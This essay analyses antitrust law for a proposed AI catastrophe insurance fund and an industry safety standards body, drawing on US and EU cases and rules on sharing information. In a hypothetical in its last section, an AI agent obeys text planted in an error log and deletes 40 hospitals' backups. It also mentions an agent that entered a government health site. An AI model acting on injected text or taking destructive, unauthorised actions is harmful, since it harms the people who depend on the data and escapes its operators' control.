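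### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements between separate companies, so a developer acting alone may delay its own model for any reason. Courts normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal without further inquiry.

Courts weigh most other agreements case by case. The challenger must show harm to competition, and the companies must then show a benefit. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same benefit. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the damages.

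A joint insurer would probably get this case-by-case treatment, because the developers would be creating cover that none of them can buy alone, and an insurer has to set premiums. An agreement on when to release models would be much harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering is dangerous, but the court held that companies cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

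A joint program with a public purpose can become a way for its members to agree that none of them will act before the others. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

### How far does the insurance exemption reach?

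The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts conduct from federal antitrust law if it is part of the business of insurance, a state regulates it, and it does not involve boycott, coercion or intimidation. The exemption allows American insurers to pool their loss records and agree on standard policy wording. A state-regulated AI mutual could probably rely on it to set common premiums and terms. A mutual based in Bermuda, like NEIL, would have a weaker claim.

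The antitrust exemption for the business of insurance does not cover everything an insurer does. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments and charges were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the exemption did not apply, partly because the committee's members came from outside the insurance industry and its advice did not spread any risk. The ruling left the committee open to an ordinary antitrust suit but did not make it illegal. A panel of AI developers that reviewed claims against a competitor could also be open to suit, and an agreement among developers to slow down training almost certainly would be, even if they wrote it into an insurance policy.

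The Supreme Court explained what counts as a boycott in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to narrow the standard liability policy, including by removing pollution cover. The policy was written by the Insurance Services Office, which has since written the AI exclusions. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five on this point, said that companies that jointly refuse to sell cover except on certain terms are only agreeing on terms, which the exemption can protect. They are boycotting if they also withhold unrelated business to force the other side to give in. The Court found that the states had alleged enough of this for the case to continue.

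On that reasoning, an AI fund and its reinsurers could jointly refuse to insure a model without safeguards. But if the reinsurers also refused to cover the developer's offices against fire until it withdrew the model, they would lose the exemption. The court also held that American law applied to reinsurers in London whose conduct was meant to affect the American market and did affect it, so a fund would not escape that law by moving abroad.

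A state law that told developers to run the fund would not automatically protect them from antitrust law either. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, after it drove non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. The Court held that the board could claim the state's immunity from antitrust law only if state officials actively supervised it.

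### European law and the shipowners' clubs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Such an agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market.

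Until March 31, 2017, a regulation known as the insurance block exemption spared insurers much of this analysis by automatically allowing certain insurance pools. A pool for new risks qualified for its first three years, whatever its market share, and AI catastrophes might well have counted as new risks. The European Commission let the regulation lapse, so the founders of a pool must now judge for themselves whether it satisfies Article 101, and they can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide sales if they are wrong.

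The Commission's dealings with the shipowners' P&I clubs are the best guide to how it might treat an AI fund. Besides sharing large claims and reinsurance, the clubs had agreed to limit how far one club could undercut another to win a shipowner's business. The Commission approved a revised version of these rules in 1985. In the late 1990s it objected to two of the rules then in force.

One rule made every club offer the same very high level of cover, about $18 billion, although many shipowners wanted to buy less. The clubs reduced it to $4.25 billion. The other rule restricted price competition even over the clubs' own administrative costs. Suppose a shipowner paid $1 million, of which $800,000 went toward claims and reinsurance and $200,000 toward administration. The clubs could arguably stop a rival from undercutting the $800,000, because every club helped pay the largest claims and all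 would suffer if one charged too little. That argument did not apply to the $200,000. The clubs agreed to compete on administrative costs, and the Commission approved the arrangement in 1999.

The Commission did not object to insurers sharing the claims themselves, reasoning that they do not restrict competition by pooling risks that none of them could cover alone. In 2010 it opened another investigation, over whether the rules shut out other insurers, and closed it two years later for lack of evidence.

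An AI fund could use the same argument for sharing the cost of a $100 billion accident. It would have to justify every further rule separately, including one that forced a small developer to buy more cover than its models required. The comparison is also limited because shipowners can choose among twelve clubs, while AI developers would probably have only one fund.

The Commission has been much stricter when companies agree to hold back a technology. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Similarly, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for incident reports, but not on how safe to make their models.

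### The standards body and the waiver

Developers were already arguing over these limits in 2026 because of a plan to set safety standards together. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most advanced models before release. According to TechCentral, developers would pay for it, but independent technical experts would hold most board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests could later become compulsory for models sold in the United States, whether open or closed, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

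By September the plan no longer included a role for the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies meant to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and says that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. No established news outlet had reported a launch by the end of November. It is unclear whether the board would still have an independent majority.

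The companies modeled the body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, but government oversight is the part of that model that matters most here. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA expels can appeal to the Commission. Without government oversight, a private standards body would give competing developers neither protection unless its founders created a substitute.

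Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with these companies and would gain if they took longer to agree, but others share its concern. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, mentions fears that the proposed standards body would create a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. Meta and many of those developers would reportedly be left out of the first round of evaluations, but the body would set the test for when they must be included.

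A standards body can hurt a competitor even if it sells no insurance. An executive of a boiler-parts company sat on a committee of an engineering society and helped obtain an official letter from the society that cast doubt on a rival's safety device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. The danger would be greater if a pooled fund made the body's standard a condition of cover, because the companies that wrote the standard could then decide who was insurable.

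The founders of the proposed body disagreed about whether they needed legal protection. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need one to work together on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The two men may have had different activities in mind. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's waiver as allowing developers to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Discussing such limits is far riskier under antitrust law than exchanging warnings about a flaw.

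Current and former antitrust officials mostly agreed that an exemption was unnecessary. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, President Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

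Amodei soon had some reason for his caution. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (The Korea Times, 2026). They must still prove that the executives made an agreement rather than merely expressing similar opinions in public.

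By early December, the Justice Department had brought no known antitrust case over the slowdown or the standards body. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, invited developers to bring concerns to the department, which was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It had published no replacement by the summer of 2026, when aicentral's online essay *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared.

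The founders of a fund could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched this program in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Requesting a letter would still be worthwhile because the founders would have to describe their rules precisely. But a letter cannot prevent a private lawsuit, and a later administration can reverse the department's position.

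Congress could offer firmer protection. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Its supporters had added it to the annual defense bill, according to Claims Journal's source. Even if it passed, it would protect only the exchange of warnings, and decisions about premiums, admission to the fund and release dates would remain under ordinary law.

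### Who may see what?

An outside manager is the most useful safeguard against leaks. The manager would collect confidential figures from each member, calculate the contributions and tell each member only what it owed. Managers do similar work for the shipowners' clubs. In an AI fund, the manager should answer to the trustees and have no consulting contracts with members.

However, exchanging information through a manager is not always lawful. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two federal appeals court decisions on software that recommends prices to competing businesses. Both depended on whether the software pooled the businesses' non-public information. A manager who uses members' confidential information to set insurance premiums is doing an insurer's job, but using it to advise members on what to charge for AI services could make the fund the center of a cartel.

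The confidentiality rules should also cover investors, because some developers own stakes in others. Microsoft, which builds its own models, holds about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to aicentral, and Google has a stake in Anthropic. The staff who prepare OpenAI's filings for the fund should therefore not share another member's information with Microsoft or receive Microsoft's information.

Aggregated reports are safe only if readers cannot use them to work out individual members' figures. Suppose three members spend an average of $400 million a year on safety tests. A member that spent $300 million knows that the other two spent $900 million between them. If one of those two then leaves and the fund publishes a new average, the first member can work out what each had spent. American regulators used to apply a rule of thumb to surveys in health care: an outsider should collect the data,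 the figures should be at least three months old, and at least five companies should contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of the total. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. A fund whose five members had shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent would have failed it because two members' shares exceed a quarter. With so few developers, the fund should publish ranges or long-term trends, and in some cases it should publish nothing.

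Letting only claims staff see members' files would prevent more leaks than aggregating the data, but it conflicts with one of the attractions of a mutual, which Trout and his co-authors expect to borrow engineers from its members. An engineer who saw a rival's training method would still know it after returning to work. Borrowed engineers could instead design tests and review anonymous results. Permanent staff should do the inspections, with software recording which files they open.

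### Joining and leaving

A fund whose members compete with each other is most likely to break the law when it controls who can join. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose bylaws made it hard for newspapers that competed with existing members to join. An AI fund should publish its admission criteria, have the outside manager apply them, and give members no vote on individual applicants.

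The criteria must also measure how dangerous a model is, not how its developer does business. A rule that every member must be able to switch off its model remotely would exclude all open models, including harmless ones. To exclude only the dangerous ones, the fund could require any model above a set level of cyber capability to have safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. Some open models would still fail that test, and the fund should be free to refuse them. Small developers could pay a lower fee for tests. If the fund exempted start-ups instead, as Hassabis suggests, their victims would have no cover.

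A fund needs to be able to expel members to enforce its safety rules. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that an office-supply cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a store without a hearing. The expulsion might have been automatically illegal if the cooperative had had market power or controlled something the store needed to compete. A fund that was the only insurer of AI catastrophes would control something developers needed to compete, especially if the law required them to insure.

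The fund should give a member written reasons for a decision against it and let the member appeal to an arbitrator whom no developer chose. Cover should normally continue during the appeal, perhaps at a higher price. If the manager finds that a model poses an immediate danger, the fund could exclude that model from cover at once, with an appeal within 30 days. This process is slower than a board vote but harder for rivals to abuse.

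### A report that contains lessons and secrets

Suppose developer B's AI agent manages storage for a cloud company. The agent is told to free up disk space, but it mistakes text in an error log for an instruction and deletes the backups of 40 hospitals, causing $3 billion in losses. B sends the fund a 60-page report. The fund's manager has to separate what other developers need to know from what would help them compete.

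| Part of the report | Claims staff see | Other developers see |
|---|---|---|
| How the text misled the agent | Everything | A warning within 24 hours |
| The emergency fix, human approval before any backup is deleted | Everything | The fix, in the same warning |
| The training method that made the agent rush | Everything | A test for the same behavior |
| Settings of B's safety filter | Everything | Nothing, since attackers could use them |
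| Hospital and patient records | What they need to value claims | Nothing |
| Price and release date of B's next model | Nothing; B removes them before filing | Nothing |

The warning should also go to developers outside the fund, because their agents may have the same flaw and withholding it would give members an unfair advantage. The warning closely resembles the technical information covered by a 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. According to Mondaq, the agencies thought that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq adds that this reasoning does not necessarily extend to sharing information about release dates or the pace of development.

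The training method is harder to share because the safety lesson is also a trade secret. B had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks quickly and had not penalized it for destroying data. The manager's engineers could turn this into a test in which an agent has to free up space and the easiest way is to delete backups. Each developer would run the test on its own models and report the result only to the manager. The other developers would find out whether they had the same problem without learning B's method.

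If the test missed the problem in some models, the manager might have to disclose part of the method. Suppose disclosure would cost B $20 million in lost advantage and had a 1 percent chance of preventing another $3 billion accident. The expected benefit would be $30 million, so the manager should disclose that part, and the fund could compensate B for the loss. B should have 48 hours to argue to an independent reviewer that a narrower disclosure would work as well.

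The accident would also tempt the members to discuss their next releases. B can postpone a model on its own, and the manager can refuse to cover any model that fails the test. Each of the other developers can then fix its agents and release them as soon as they pass. If the members instead agreed not to release any agents until spring, even a developer with a safe agent would have to wait, and the agreement would look much like the one alleged in the September lawsuit.

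Confidentiality inside the fund should not keep B's report from claimants or the government. A court can let the hospitals' experts read the training records if they agree to show them to nobody else. B may also owe reports to several governments. California already requires them. Australia plans to, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website and the government judged the company's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Australian announcement does not address how officials may use what companies disclose. A developer that fears a report will become evidence against it may write as little as the law allows. The fund could counter this by promising not to raise a member's contribution over a near miss that it reported promptly and in full, while keeping the right to charge more for one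 the member hid.
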